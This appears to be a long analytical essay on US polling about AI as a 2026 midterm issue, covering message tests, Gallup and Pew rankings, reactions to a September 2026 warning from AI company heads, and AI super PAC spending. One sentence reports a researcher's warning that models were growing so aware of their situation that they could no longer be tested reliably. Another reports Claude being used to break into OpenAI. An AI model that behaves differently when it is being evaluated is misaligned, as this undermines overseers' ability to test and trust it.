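| Consent and pay for artists whose work AI copies | +1.3 points | 69th percentile |
| Age checks and a ban on companion bots for children | +1.3 points | 68th percentile |
| Standing up to Trump and technology billionaires over data centers | +0.6 points | 30th percentile |
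| Opposing data centers that shift costs onto communities | +0.6 points | 28th percentile |
| Using AI to prepare for extreme weather | +0.4 points | 20th percentile |

Small differences between these messages may be noise. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), a memo on the same research, gives a total of 5,428 respondents, which is a small sample for detecting differences of one or two points.

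In a later memo on gas prices, Blue Rose Research (2026) said that its percentiles rank a message against others on subjects such as inflation, abortion and the economy. If the governor messages were ranked the same way, the best AI message beat 95% of the messages it was compared with. It also did about as well as promises of cheaper electricity. The Center for American Progress found that such promises moved voting intentions for the House by 1.1 to 1.8 points, but the tests involved different offices and messages, so the comparison is rough.

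AI messages may rank high because voters have not heard them before, so a high rank does not mean that AI matters more to voters than abortion. Most people already know where the parties stand on abortion, and many chose their party partly for that reason, so another message on the subject can change few votes. If novelty does explain the rank of AI messages, their effect could shrink once both parties have a position on AI.

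Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports experiments on more than 1,000 videos, in which populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. The example it prints warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises a guaranteed job, protected income, health care and housing, paid for by corporations and billionaires. A video like that can't show whether people responded to AI or to the promise of a guaranteed income.

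*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, dismissed the report as a Democratic messaging document. A partisan purpose does affect which messages the firm tests and publishes, but it does not bias a random comparison between people who saw a video and people who did not. None of the governor messages mentioned extinction or losing control of AI, so they provide little evidence about whether a candidate could win votes by campaigning on AI risk.

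Researchers could show people pairs of candidates whose party and positions on inflation, abortion and AI varied at random, and ask which candidate they would vote for. They could then compare how much each position changed a candidate's vote share. The AI positions would have to include slowing the most powerful models, because voters who reward a candidate for protecting children from chatbots may not care about that. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 10,000 people in each to detect a two-point change reliably, although showing each person several pairs would reduce that number. Even a well-designed experiment would tell every respondent where the candidates stood on AI, which many voters in a real election never learn.

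## Where AI ranked among voters' priorities before September 2026

Polls and campaign videos about AI prompt people to think about it. Gallup's most-important-problem question does not mention AI, and almost nobody brought it up in July 2026. Of the 1,200 adults Gallup interviewed, fewer than six (below 0.5%) named "advancement of computers/technology," while about 330 named the government or poor leadership.

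From January to July, between 26% and 32% of American adults named poor leadership as the country's most important problem. Technology reached 1% in April, and Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running table of the results, shows it at 1% again in August. In a sample of this size, one more respondent can turn "below 0.5%" into 1%, so neither month was a surge. Still, 1% of American adults is about 2.7 million people.

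The category is also broader than AI. It might include people worried about the effect of phones on children, so the share for AI alone could be even smaller.

### The record since 2023

In December 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement, fewer than 0.5% of Gallup's respondents named technology as the country's most important problem (Gallup, 2024). The share reached 1% in only two of the 14 monthly polls from then to January 2025, those of March and April 2024. No respondent named technology in June 2024, according to Gallup's July results (Gallup, 2024), and *Mood of the Nation* (2025) shows the same for August and September. From January to August 2026, at least one respondent named it every month. That is a very small increase given how much AI improved over the period.

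Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's percentage on Gallup's list. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the outcome was about 0.6%. A few forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and fears about AI safety to alarm the public.

Epoch AI puts the figure at 0.38% for the last four months of 2024 and 0.625% a year later, but the apparent growth may reflect the answers of only a handful of people. The 2024 average matches Gallup's monthly results only if every "below 0.5%" counts as exactly 0.5%. By that method, three months below 0.5% and one month at 1% would be enough to produce 0.625%.

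The same forecasters overestimated how quickly AI would rise in the public's ranking of national problems but underestimated how quickly AI companies would grow. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Some gradual-takeoff strategists had expected visible economic change to move AI up the public's list, but a good deal of that change happened without the rise they expected.

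### How the question changes the rank

The best evidence on question format comes from a July 2026 Pew Research Center survey, reported in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026). Pew gave each half of its sample a different version of a question about which single issue people would most like candidates for Congress in their district to talk about.

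The 1,793 people in the first half answered in their own words. About 36 of them (2%) named technology or AI, the same share as named crime. Education and the environment got 1% each, economic issues got 27%, and another 27% of people gave no answer or did not know.

The 1,761 people in the second half chose from five issues or wrote in another. AI was not one of the five, and at most 3% wrote it in, because only 3% gave answers that Pew left unsorted. Health care, which was on the list, got 19%, compared with 4% in the open version. Education rose from 1% to 5%, but foreign policy only from 4% to 5%. If AI had been a sixth option and its share had grown by a proportion within that range, it would have got between 3% and 10%.

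A larger share of respondents named AI on Pew's open question than on Gallup's in the same month, even though Gallup accepts several answers and Pew asked for only one. Pew surveyed people mostly online and Gallup by phone, but the questions also measure different things. A voter may want to hear a candidate talk about AI because she doesn't know the candidate's position, without thinking that AI is the country's worst problem.

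AI looks far more important when people rate issues one at a time. In the same Pew survey, 49% said they were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 44% for people being unable to find work and 18% for the stock market. More people were very concerned about the prices of health care (69%), food and consumer goods (66%), housing (64%), gasoline (56%) and electricity (54%).

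| Poll | Format | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, July 2026 | Open, several answers allowed | Below 0.5% |
| Pew, July 2026 | Open, one answer | 2% |
| Pew, July 2026 | Five issues, with space to write in another | Not listed, 3% at most |
| Pew, July 2026 | Rating of each economic concern | 49% very concerned |

Other issues show gaps just as wide. In April 2026, Pew asked 5,103 adults whether each of 13 things was a very big problem for the country. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026) reports the results, which can be compared with responses to Gallup's open question from the same month, although the categories do not match perfectly. For example, Pew asked about illegal immigration, while Gallup counts all mentions of immigration.

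| Problem, April 2026 | Pew: a very big problem | Gallup: named as most important |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 73% | 3% |
| Inflation | 66% | 11% |
| Federal budget deficit | 64% | 2% |
| Drugs | 55% | Below 0.5% |
| Guns | 49% | Below 0.5% |
| Climate change or environment | 39% | 1% |
| Immigration | 38% | 11% |
| Unemployment | 36% | 2% |
| AI or technology | Not asked | 1% |

More than half of adults told Pew that drug addiction was a very big problem, but almost nobody named drugs in response to Gallup's open question. Immigration ranked near the bottom of Pew's list and near the top of Gallup's because the minority who consider it a very big problem often consider it the biggest. People could therefore worry a great deal about AI even though it ranks low on the open question. The low rank mainly shows that no large group puts AI first the way some voters put immigration first.

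Issues that many people rank second or third get a larger share when a poll lets people name more problems. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a December 2025 poll, let people name up to five issues for the government to work on in the coming year. The environment got 12%, many times its share in Gallup's polls. AI was not in the top ten, where taxes came last with 13%. Several percent of people could have named AI without putting it on the list, but it was clearly not a second or third choice for a large part of the public.

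Some polls don't show how AI ranked because pollsters didn't offer it as an option. Pew's list of 13 problems included domestic and international terrorism but not AI. In July 2023, The Economist/YouGov (2023) asked 1,500 adult citizens how important 15 issues were to them and which was the most important. The issues included civil rights, civil liberties and criminal justice reform but not AI, although AI had been in the news all spring. Pollsters have reason to keep their lists stable because changing the options makes it harder to compare results over time. But this means the polls can't track concern about a new issue until it is prominent enough to be added.

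### Did the war and prices crowd AI out?

Events in 2026 offer a rough test of whether people mention AI less when bigger problems arise. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* notes that the February interviews ended on February 16, before the United States and Israel struck Iran on February 28. Fuel prices then rose.

| Gallup, 2026 | War in the Middle East | Fuel prices | All economic problems | Technology |
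|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Below 0.5% | Below 0.5% | 25% | Below 0.5% |
| April | 8% | 3% | 32% | 1% |
| August | 5% | 3% | 38% | 1% |

If the war and the economy had been crowding out AI, AI's share of mentions should have been highest in February, but it was slightly higher when people named the war and the economy most. However, mentions of immigration doubled to 20% in February and may have crowded out AI that month. The changes in AI's share are also too small to mean much.

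If nobody in July had named an economic problem, and those answers had gone to the other categories in proportion to their size, AI's share would have grown by about a third and still been below 1%. Crowding out could explain AI's low rank only if an unusually large number of the people who named prices would have named AI next. The AP-NORC poll, which allowed five answers, shows no sign of that.

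In the United States, AI competes for voters' concern with dissatisfaction with politics, which is more widespread there than in most countries. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name their country's biggest problem. According to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), the economy came first worldwide, named by a median of 23%. Politics came first in only nine countries, including the United States, and only Taiwan had a clearly higher share than the American one. Some Americans who complain about their leaders may be thinking of a failure to regulate AI, among other failures, but Gallup would record only the complaint about leaders.

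Many voters also see the congressional election as a vote on Trump. In July, 42% of registered voters told Pew that they thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against him, and 22% as a vote for him. That total of 64% compares with 50% who said at the same stage in 2022 that their vote was for or against Biden. Voters who see the election this way can worry a lot about AI without it affecting which candidate they choose.

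### Are AI's harms too distant?

People may leave AI off the list because they expect its harm to come later or to fall on someone else. Polls on jobs fit this explanation, since far more people expect AI to destroy jobs in general than expect to lose their own.

Gasoline is a useful comparison because drivers feel a price rise within days. Between January and July 2026, the share of adults very concerned about gasoline prices rose from 34% to 56% in Pew's surveys. Mentions of fuel on Gallup's list rose from below 0.5% in January to 4% in May and June, then fell to 2% in July. In July, nearly as many people were very concerned about AI in the economy as about gasoline, but fuel still had at least four times as many mentions as AI on Gallup's list. One would expect this if people name what they are already paying for.

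The same figures show that this explains little. When strong concern about something most households buy rose 22 points, mentions of it rose by only about four points at their peak. If AI began to hurt people as directly as gasoline prices do, it might rise to a few percent on Gallup's list, level with health care but still far behind immigration and inflation.

### Is AI hidden inside economic worries?

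Gallup may have counted some worries about AI under unemployment, but only 1% to 3% of respondents named unemployment in each month from January to July. Even if all of them were thinking of AI, adding them to the technology category would give AI less than 4% in its highest month. On Pew's open question, jobs and AI together got about 3%.

When people rate problems separately, the share calling unemployment a very big problem rose from 25% in February 2025 to 36% in April 2026. Most of the increase probably reflects who was president, though it would also fit a growing fear of AI, as would the gap between adults under 30 (44%) and those aged 65 and over (29%). Nearly all of the increase came from Democrats, whose share rose from 27% to 47%, while the Republican share rose from 21% to 25%. Gracia and Shepard also found that Democrats had become more worried about every other economic problem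 on the list since Trump took office.

Electricity is harder to rule out. Someone who blames a nearby data center for her power bill would most likely answer "the cost of living", which between 8% and 15% of respondents named from January to July. Gallup's results don't show how many of them had AI in mind. This matters less to a candidate than it seems, because a voter who says "cost of living" will judge candidates on her bills, and a promise to cap them may satisfy her without any limit on AI.

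### No party to agree with

In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 23% agreed with the Republicans and 22% with the Democrats. Of the 12 policy areas that Daniller and colleagues compare, AI had the highest share for "neither", followed by the budget deficit at 33%. Most of those who picked a party on AI agreed with it only somewhat. On AI, 17% of adults strongly agreed with one of the parties, compared with 47% on abortion.

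| Policy area, July 2026 | Agree with neither party | Strongly agree with one party | Named to Gallup |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51% | 17% | Below 0.5% |
| Budget deficit | 33% | 27% | 2% |
| Health care | 28% | 37% | 4% |
| Economy | 25% | 34% | 28% |
| Abortion | 24% | 47% | 1% |
| Environment and climate | 24% | 40% | 1% |
| Immigration | 21% | 43% | 12% |

The lack of a party position on AI is a weak explanation for why so few people name it on Gallup's list. Abortion and the environment offer a clear choice between the parties, yet each got only 1%. The economy dominates the list even though people are almost evenly split over which party they agree with on it. The lack of a party position better explains why worry about AI might not affect votes, since most people could not use party labels to choose a candidate on the issue.

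Cause and effect could also run the other way. When almost no voters demand a position on AI, parties have little reason to take one and annoy some of their donors. Voters then have no clear choice on the issue and no reason to think about it when they vote. AI's low rank can persist until something else changes, such as a disaster or a candidate who wins by talking about AI.

### Climate change, guns and abortion

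Three other issues that rank low among voters' priorities have influenced American politics far more than AI had by the summer of 2026. They suggest what a small group of voters can achieve and what it needs to do so.

Climate change is the issue most like AI, since the worst harm from both is global and mostly in the future. From July 2024 to January 2025, and again from January to August 2026, the environment never got more than 2% on Gallup's list. Yet in August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which included hundreds of billions of dollars in climate and energy spending. The law's name probably helped, but Democrats could also pass it partly because climate change matters much more to their own voters. In April 2026, 63% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans called climate change a very big problem, and AP-NORC found that 22% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans named the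 environment as a priority for 2026.

Climate policy was also vulnerable because it relied on one party's support. In July 2025, a Republican Congress ended or shortened many of the law's tax credits, in the same budget bill from which the Senate had removed the moratorium on state AI laws. Worry about AI is spread more evenly between the parties, so AI rules might better survive a change of government. But this also means that neither party has a large bloc of voters pressing it to pass them.

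A shocking event can move an issue up the rankings briefly. After a gunman killed four people at Apalachee High School in Georgia on September 4, 2024, mentions of guns in Gallup's poll that month rose from 1% to 5%, and another 2% of answers were about school shootings. By October, weeks before a presidential election, both were back below 0.5%. Mentions of AI might follow the same course after a warning shot, gaining a few points for a month and then falling to almost nothing. Gun control groups and their opponents have staff and members ready to act while attention is high. Gradual-takeoff strategists who rely on a warning shot would need similar organisations in place beforehand, because public attention may fade before a bill is written.

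Between 1998 and 2018, abortion shaped which candidates could win a party's nomination and which judges a president could appoint, yet few voters named it as the issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. Pew asked registered voters that question seven times in those years, in nearly the same words as in 2026. Abortion never got more than 4%, and in June 2018 it got 2%, the same share as AI in July 2026. The comparison with 2026 is rough because Pew did the earlier interviews by phone. On Gallup's list, abortion reached 4% from August to October 2024, shortly before ten states voted on abortion measures, and dropped to 2% in November.

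A 2% share therefore doesn't prove that politicians can ignore AI. But AI lacks most of what gave abortion its influence. Opponents and supporters of abortion rights had spent decades building organisations, and their members knew which side each candidate was on. The voters who want to hear about AI may not want the same thing, because Pew's category covers anyone who mentioned technology, including people who want more data centers or want social media kept from children.

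A midterm House race draws roughly 250,000 votes. If 1% of voters, or 2,500 people, chose a candidate based on AI and all of them switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 5,000 votes, or two percentage points, which is enough to decide a close race. But if four in five of those people already supported the candidate they preferred on AI, only 500 could switch, and the margin would change by 0.4 points. Very few races are that close. A small group is more likely to decide a primary, because fewer people vote and party labels do not settle the choice.

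There was little sign before September 2026 of single-issue voters on AI risk. The people most likely to vote this way are those who think AI will probably cause human extinction, but in the 2026 poll that found 27% of registered voters holding this view, nearly all of them left AI out of their top two issues. Some may have given the pollster an answer they hardly believed, and others may think that no candidate could do anything about the risk.

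An intense minority also has to be noticed by politicians. In April 2026, Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff to pick the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). Inflation and the cost of living got 93%, energy 14%, and AI and data centers together 6%, with almost no difference between Democratic and Republican staff. The staff were guessing and may have been wrong. But aides help decide which letters and calls a member of Congress hears about, and few of them expected to hear about AI from voters.

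## What the warnings of September 2026 changed

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast, and the president called the alarm a conspiracy. Pollsters covering the midterm elections asked about AI repeatedly over the next seven weeks. Gradual-takeoff strategists had expected alarming news to make the public more concerned. If they were right, worry about AI should have risen after mid-September, and voters should have ranked AI higher among their priorities.

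### What the public heard

The exchange began with "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He urged all leading AI companies to treat an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, as if it had happened to them.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) collected the replies in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*. Musk answered, "Dario is right." Altman also agreed, but later explained that pacing meant going slower than the companies otherwise could, not stopping. Barack Obama wrote that the potential impact of AI was not overhyped and that voluntary standards would not be enough. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought pacing was too little and warned that models were becoming so aware of their situation that researchers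 were losing the ability to test them.

In the same month, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

President Trump wrote of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that he said pleased only China. His allies were less dismissive of the danger. Vice President JD Vance told AI companies that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop. David Sacks said the companies needed no one's permission to slow down, and that if they didn't, people would know the warnings were a bid for favourable rules or an "election-season psyop".

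In a poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 60% of the electorate and 65% of swing voters thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. So if the warnings failed to change what voters cared about, disbelief can't be the main reason.

### Worry after the warnings

On September 16, Politico published a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Among both Trump voters and Harris voters, 17% thought this was almost certain. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) connected the result to the warnings from industry figures. Landymore (2026) overstated the result in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, since someone can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

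Reports of the Politico poll do not compare the 63% with an earlier answer to the same question. The closest older figure is from a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 61% said AI could threaten humanity's future. Politico's phrase "moderate risk" differs from "could threaten", so the two figures can't show a trend, but a majority would probably have given Politico much the same answer three years earlier.

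The AP-NORC poll has the same limitation, but its timing was better because its interviews ran from September 24 to 28, after the exchange had been in the news for more than a week. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Among people who gave an opinion, about 65% said "too fast", below the 71 to 75% in Pew's and YouGov's polls earlier in the year. The pollsters worded their questions differently, but there is no sign of a jump.

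On September 30, Quinnipiac University reported the month's highest level of concern, with 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. It also found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 43% were concerned that AI would end the human race. Some of the 30-point difference may be a real increase, but the questions also differed, and it is easier to be concerned about a "potential threat" than about the end of the human race. Quinnipiac also noted in its commentary that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm each other.

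Few people seem to have concluded that AI development should end. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow it down but not stop it, which is close to what Altman had said he meant. Hashim and colleagues cite polling in which 60 percent of the electorate wanted to slow AI down to make it safe, even if China got ahead. Because that question included the drawback Trump had raised, it is a harder test of support for a slowdown than most. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought it extremely or very important for the government's approach to AI to include competing with China.

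Two repeated questions give a better view of change.

| Question | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% |
| Workers who fear technology could make their job obsolete (Gallup) | 20% (2025) | 27% |

The first two rows come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Unless moderates had become much calmer, the national share was higher than in 2023, but the two readings are three years apart. Democrats were already much more worried than Republicans in March 2026. The gap was similar in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from September 18 to 21 in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.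 Trump's attack on the warnings did not create this divide, though it may have helped keep Republicans calm.

The third row comes from Saad (2026), *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. Gallup published it on September 15, the same week as Trump's reply, so most or all of the interviews must have come before the public argument, and fear for jobs was growing without Amodei's influence.

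AP-NORC's results appear to differ from those of the spring only in how concern varies by age. People under 30 were more likely than those aged 60 and over to express concern about the pace of AI, whereas in YouGov's early May poll the older group was more likely to do so. Young people may have taken the September warnings more seriously, or they may answer differently when a pollster changes the options. It would take a second AP-NORC poll to find out.

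### AI's rank after the warnings

Within days of Amodei's essay, the pollster David Shor reported that AI ranked 22nd among voters' most important issues, roughly tied with crime. Later polls gave similar results, and *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) includes most of them. In a national poll by The New York Times and Siena University, published on October 23, voters named in their own words the issue that mattered most to their vote. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers, tying the subject for 19th place, while 22% named the economy.

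| Poll, 2026 | What people did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, July | Named one issue for candidates to discuss | 2%, level with crime |
| Gallup, August | Named the country's main problem or problems | 1% |
| Shor, September | Ranked issues by importance | 22nd, about level with crime |
| NYT/Siena, battleground states, early October | Named one issue | Below 1%, ahead of crime |
| NYT/Siena, national, October | Named one issue | Below 0.5%, joint 19th |
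| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Picked the country's main problem | 3%, ahead of education |

Hashim and colleagues give no earlier results from Shor, the Times or Reuters for the same questions, so the table can only compare new polls with the most similar old ones. The open questions match most closely, and their October figures are no higher than the summer ones. AI was also about level with crime in July, before any of the warnings.

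The 3% in October's Reuters/Ipsos poll, an apparent rise, is about what one would expect if nothing had changed, because the poll asked a closed question. If Pew had included AI in its short list of issues in July, AI would probably have received between 3% and 10%.

Hashim and colleagues call it remarkable that AI ranked ahead of crime, gun policy and racism in the battleground states. Ranks this far down a list depend on very few people. If six of 1,000 voters in an open-ended poll name AI, five name crime and four name guns, two voters changing their answers can reverse the order. The higher figure in battleground states could also come mostly from rounding, since 0.6% would be reported as "below 1%" and 0.4% as "below 0.5%".

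Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported on October 29 that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led Gallup's list of midterm issues, which voters rate one at a time. The economy and health care were each "extremely important" to 50% of registered voters (Khatib, 2026, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*). On the eve of the vote, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that an AP-NORC survey also placed the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

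These ratings can change sharply after major events. After a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, 55% of voters told Gallup (2022) that gun policy was extremely important to their vote, level with the economy. Four months later, after Congress had passed a gun law, the figure was 17 points lower. By contrast, no rating in 2026 put AI anywhere near the economy.

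Data centers did much better than AI risk when voters were asked to rate an issue's importance. *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,765 adults that ended the day before the election. In it, 42% of registered voters said that limiting data center construction was very important or the most important issue. Slightly fewer, 38%, said the same about keeping transgender women and girls out of women's sports, which had been a campaign issue for years. However, opposition to local data centers had been rising since early 2026, and voters could oppose them without having heard of Amodei.

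In the same poll, 48% of registered voters said the cost of living would decide their vote, 26% said democratic norms and 13% said immigration, which left at most 13% for all other issues.

### Could a rise from 1% to 3% be chance?

Suppose two polls ask the same question of 1,000 randomly chosen people each, one in August and one in October. Ten people name AI in the first (1%) and 30 in the second (3%). The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the polls would typically vary by chance, is

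√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0062, or 0.62 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about 1.2 points. The two-point rise is larger than that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The true rise is plausibly between about 0.8 and 3.2 points.

Real polls are less precise than simple random samples because pollsters weight some respondents more than others to make the sample match the population. AP-NORC reported a margin of 2.9 points for its 2,140 adults, about 1.4 times the margin for a simple random sample of that size. Applying the same factor here increases the margin from 1.2 to about 1.7 points, so the rise would still be statistically significant, but only barely.

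Because of rounding, a published rise from 1% to 3% can be within the margin of error. If 14 people named AI in the first poll and 25 in the second, a pollster would publish 1% and 3%, but the actual rise would be only 1.1 points, which is within even the smaller margin. A rise from exactly 1% to exactly 2% would also fall just within that margin.

The calculation works only when two polls ask the same question in the same way. The difference between Gallup's 1% for August and the 3% from Reuters and Ipsos would pass the test but mean very little, because one question was open-ended and the other offered a fixed set of answers.

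Polls of this size can therefore detect a large change in AI's rank but would usually miss a doubling from 0.5% to 1%. But if four people in a random sample of 1,000 name AI, the true share is unlikely to be much above 1%. The warnings almost certainly did not raise the share naming AI to 3% on an open question like the one the Times and Siena asked.

### Other news in the same weeks

Even a clear rise or fall would be hard to attribute to the warnings. Khatib reports that gasoline prices rose 9.1% in September alone and that energy as a whole cost 20.4% more than a year before. The war with Iran also continued. Energy prices or the war could have kept more people from naming AI on questions that allow only one answer.

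Other events would have made people more worried about AI. Data centers were prominent in several major races by early October, so many voters were seeing campaign material about AI that had nothing to do with the warnings. In the week of Trump's reply, security researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to break into OpenAI and reach many of its technical secrets. Anthropic also said that AI now led more than a quarter of its research and development. If worry did grow, the break-in or the fear of higher power bills could explain it as easily as a chief executive's warning.

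The election also changed what people had in mind when they answered polls. Lange reports that 48% of those who had voted or planned to vote thought of their ballot as a vote against Trump, and 25% as a vote for him. Once Trump had taken a side, some answers about AI probably reflected people's opinions of him. In the AP-NORC poll, two-thirds of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, but his overall approval ratings had fallen to the lowest of his career.

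Pollsters could have gathered better evidence. One with interviews under way when Amodei published could have compared people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after, before prices or campaign ads had time to change much. Annenberg, which had interviewed many of the same people twice in 2026, could have interviewed them again in late September to see who had changed their minds. Polls in Canada or Britain would also have helped, since people there could read the same essay without being in the middle of an American election.

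### A small rise or almost none

Hashim and colleagues think the October polls show an early stage of something larger. Almost nobody voted on the basis of AI in 2024, but by 2026 it was at least among the issues voters considered. They quote Brad Carson, who leads a network of campaign groups favouring AI safety, as saying that voters who care intensely about an issue matter even when they are a small part of the electorate. Carson has an interest in that conclusion, as do the industry-backed groups that dismissed AI as an election issue in theirs. His point about small groups is sound, but it doesn't depend on the September warnings.

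The other reading is that the warnings drew a great deal of attention but barely changed the public's priorities. Politico, CBS News, YouGov, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC all published or conducted polls on AI within about two weeks, so news organizations at least thought the subject had become important. Yet AI ranked 22nd in Shor's polling at the height of the coverage. The timing matters because attention can fade within weeks, as it did after the Apalachee High School shooting. A poll in late October 2026 could have missed a short peak in concern about AI, but Shor's is very unlikely to have missed one unless he had collected most of his answers before the essay came out.

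The second reading fits the evidence better. A rise of half a point is still possible and could matter in a close race, but anyone who expected alarm from the people building AI to make it a leading issue within weeks was wrong. Gradual-takeoff strategists can answer that the warnings were only words and a warning shot that hurt people would do more. The gun figures support them on ratings but give less reason to expect the effect to last.

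The 17% who told Politico that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity are more puzzling. If they answered sincerely, and if the Times and Siena polled a similar electorate, at least 97% of them named something other than AI as the issue that mattered most to their vote. Some may feel like Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, who told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *The Terminator*, in which robots turn on people, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

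## How candidates and donors treated AI in the 2026 campaigns

Voters who fear AI can act on that fear in an election only if candidates differ on AI policy. Campaigns barely mentioned AI policy in 2024. By late September 2026, more than 700 candidates had run digital ads about data centers (Greenwood 2026, *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*). Rival groups of donors had also spent tens of millions of dollars to influence who would write AI rules. Very few candidates talked about the risk of humans losing control of AI.

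Ads show what the people who run campaigns think will win votes. These people study voters for a living, but they can be wrong, and they change their message to suit the voters in the next election. Up to June, Republicans in competitive House districts spent more on primary ads that mentioned Trump than on any other kind, according to Cook Political Report's *Tracking Issue Trends, Weekly* (2026). By October, Republican ads rarely mentioned him, according to a Washington Post analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Key Takeaways from Midterm Campaign Advertising* (2026).

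Donations are weaker evidence about voters, because investors in AI companies have reason to want friendly members of Congress whatever the public thinks of AI.

In the 2024 campaign, AI came up mostly as a tool for making fakes. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cites deepfakes of Taylor Swift endorsing Trump and robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted only two ads by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. The group's own search of broadcasts and ad libraries covered only July to October 2026, so its earlier figure may not be comparable with its later ones, but nobody seems to dispute that ads rarely mentioned the subject.

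### Who paid

The first large AI super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives. It wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Other major donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investor Ron Conway. Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, which had helped elect more than 50 candidates in 2024.

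Public First launched months later to counter it. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money went to elections, and Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Other donors therefore had to pay for the campaign ads, although a gift that covers a group's other costs makes it easier to raise money for ads. Anthropic is an AI company with a stake in how AI is regulated, so the contest was partly between two parts of the same industry.

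Two smaller groups joined the safety side in 2026. The mid-October figures in the table come from *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

| Group | What it wanted | Who was behind it | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light rules, set nationally | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans, Conway | $28.4 million by mid-October |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic, Amodei and others | At least $22 million in primaries |
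| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger regulation | By its own description, workers and activists | $1.2 million against candidates backed by Leading the Future |
| Tomorrow Together | Defeat of Republicans who voted to block state AI laws | A Democratic group | $4 million announced |

The figure for Public First is an estimate. Sledge found in federal filings that the two big networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Leading the Future spent at most $28.4 million of that, so Public First spent at least $22.3 million. The industry's critics therefore spent about as much on the primaries as the industry did, and perhaps more.

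By autumn Leading the Future was struggling. It reported no new donations from July to September. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and an aide to Conway said Conway regretted giving. The super PAC's spending to mid-October and its remaining $20 million or so add up to less than half of what it launched with. The withdrawn donation may explain some of the gap. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, so the public filings may not show where all the money went. A watchdog alleged that this routing broke disclosure rules.

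AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign, according to a count that Stan cites. That is about 2% of the $3.69 billion in outside spending that Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) records for House and Senate races. Most candidates faced no AI money, but a candidate in one of the few races the networks focused on could face an overwhelming amount.

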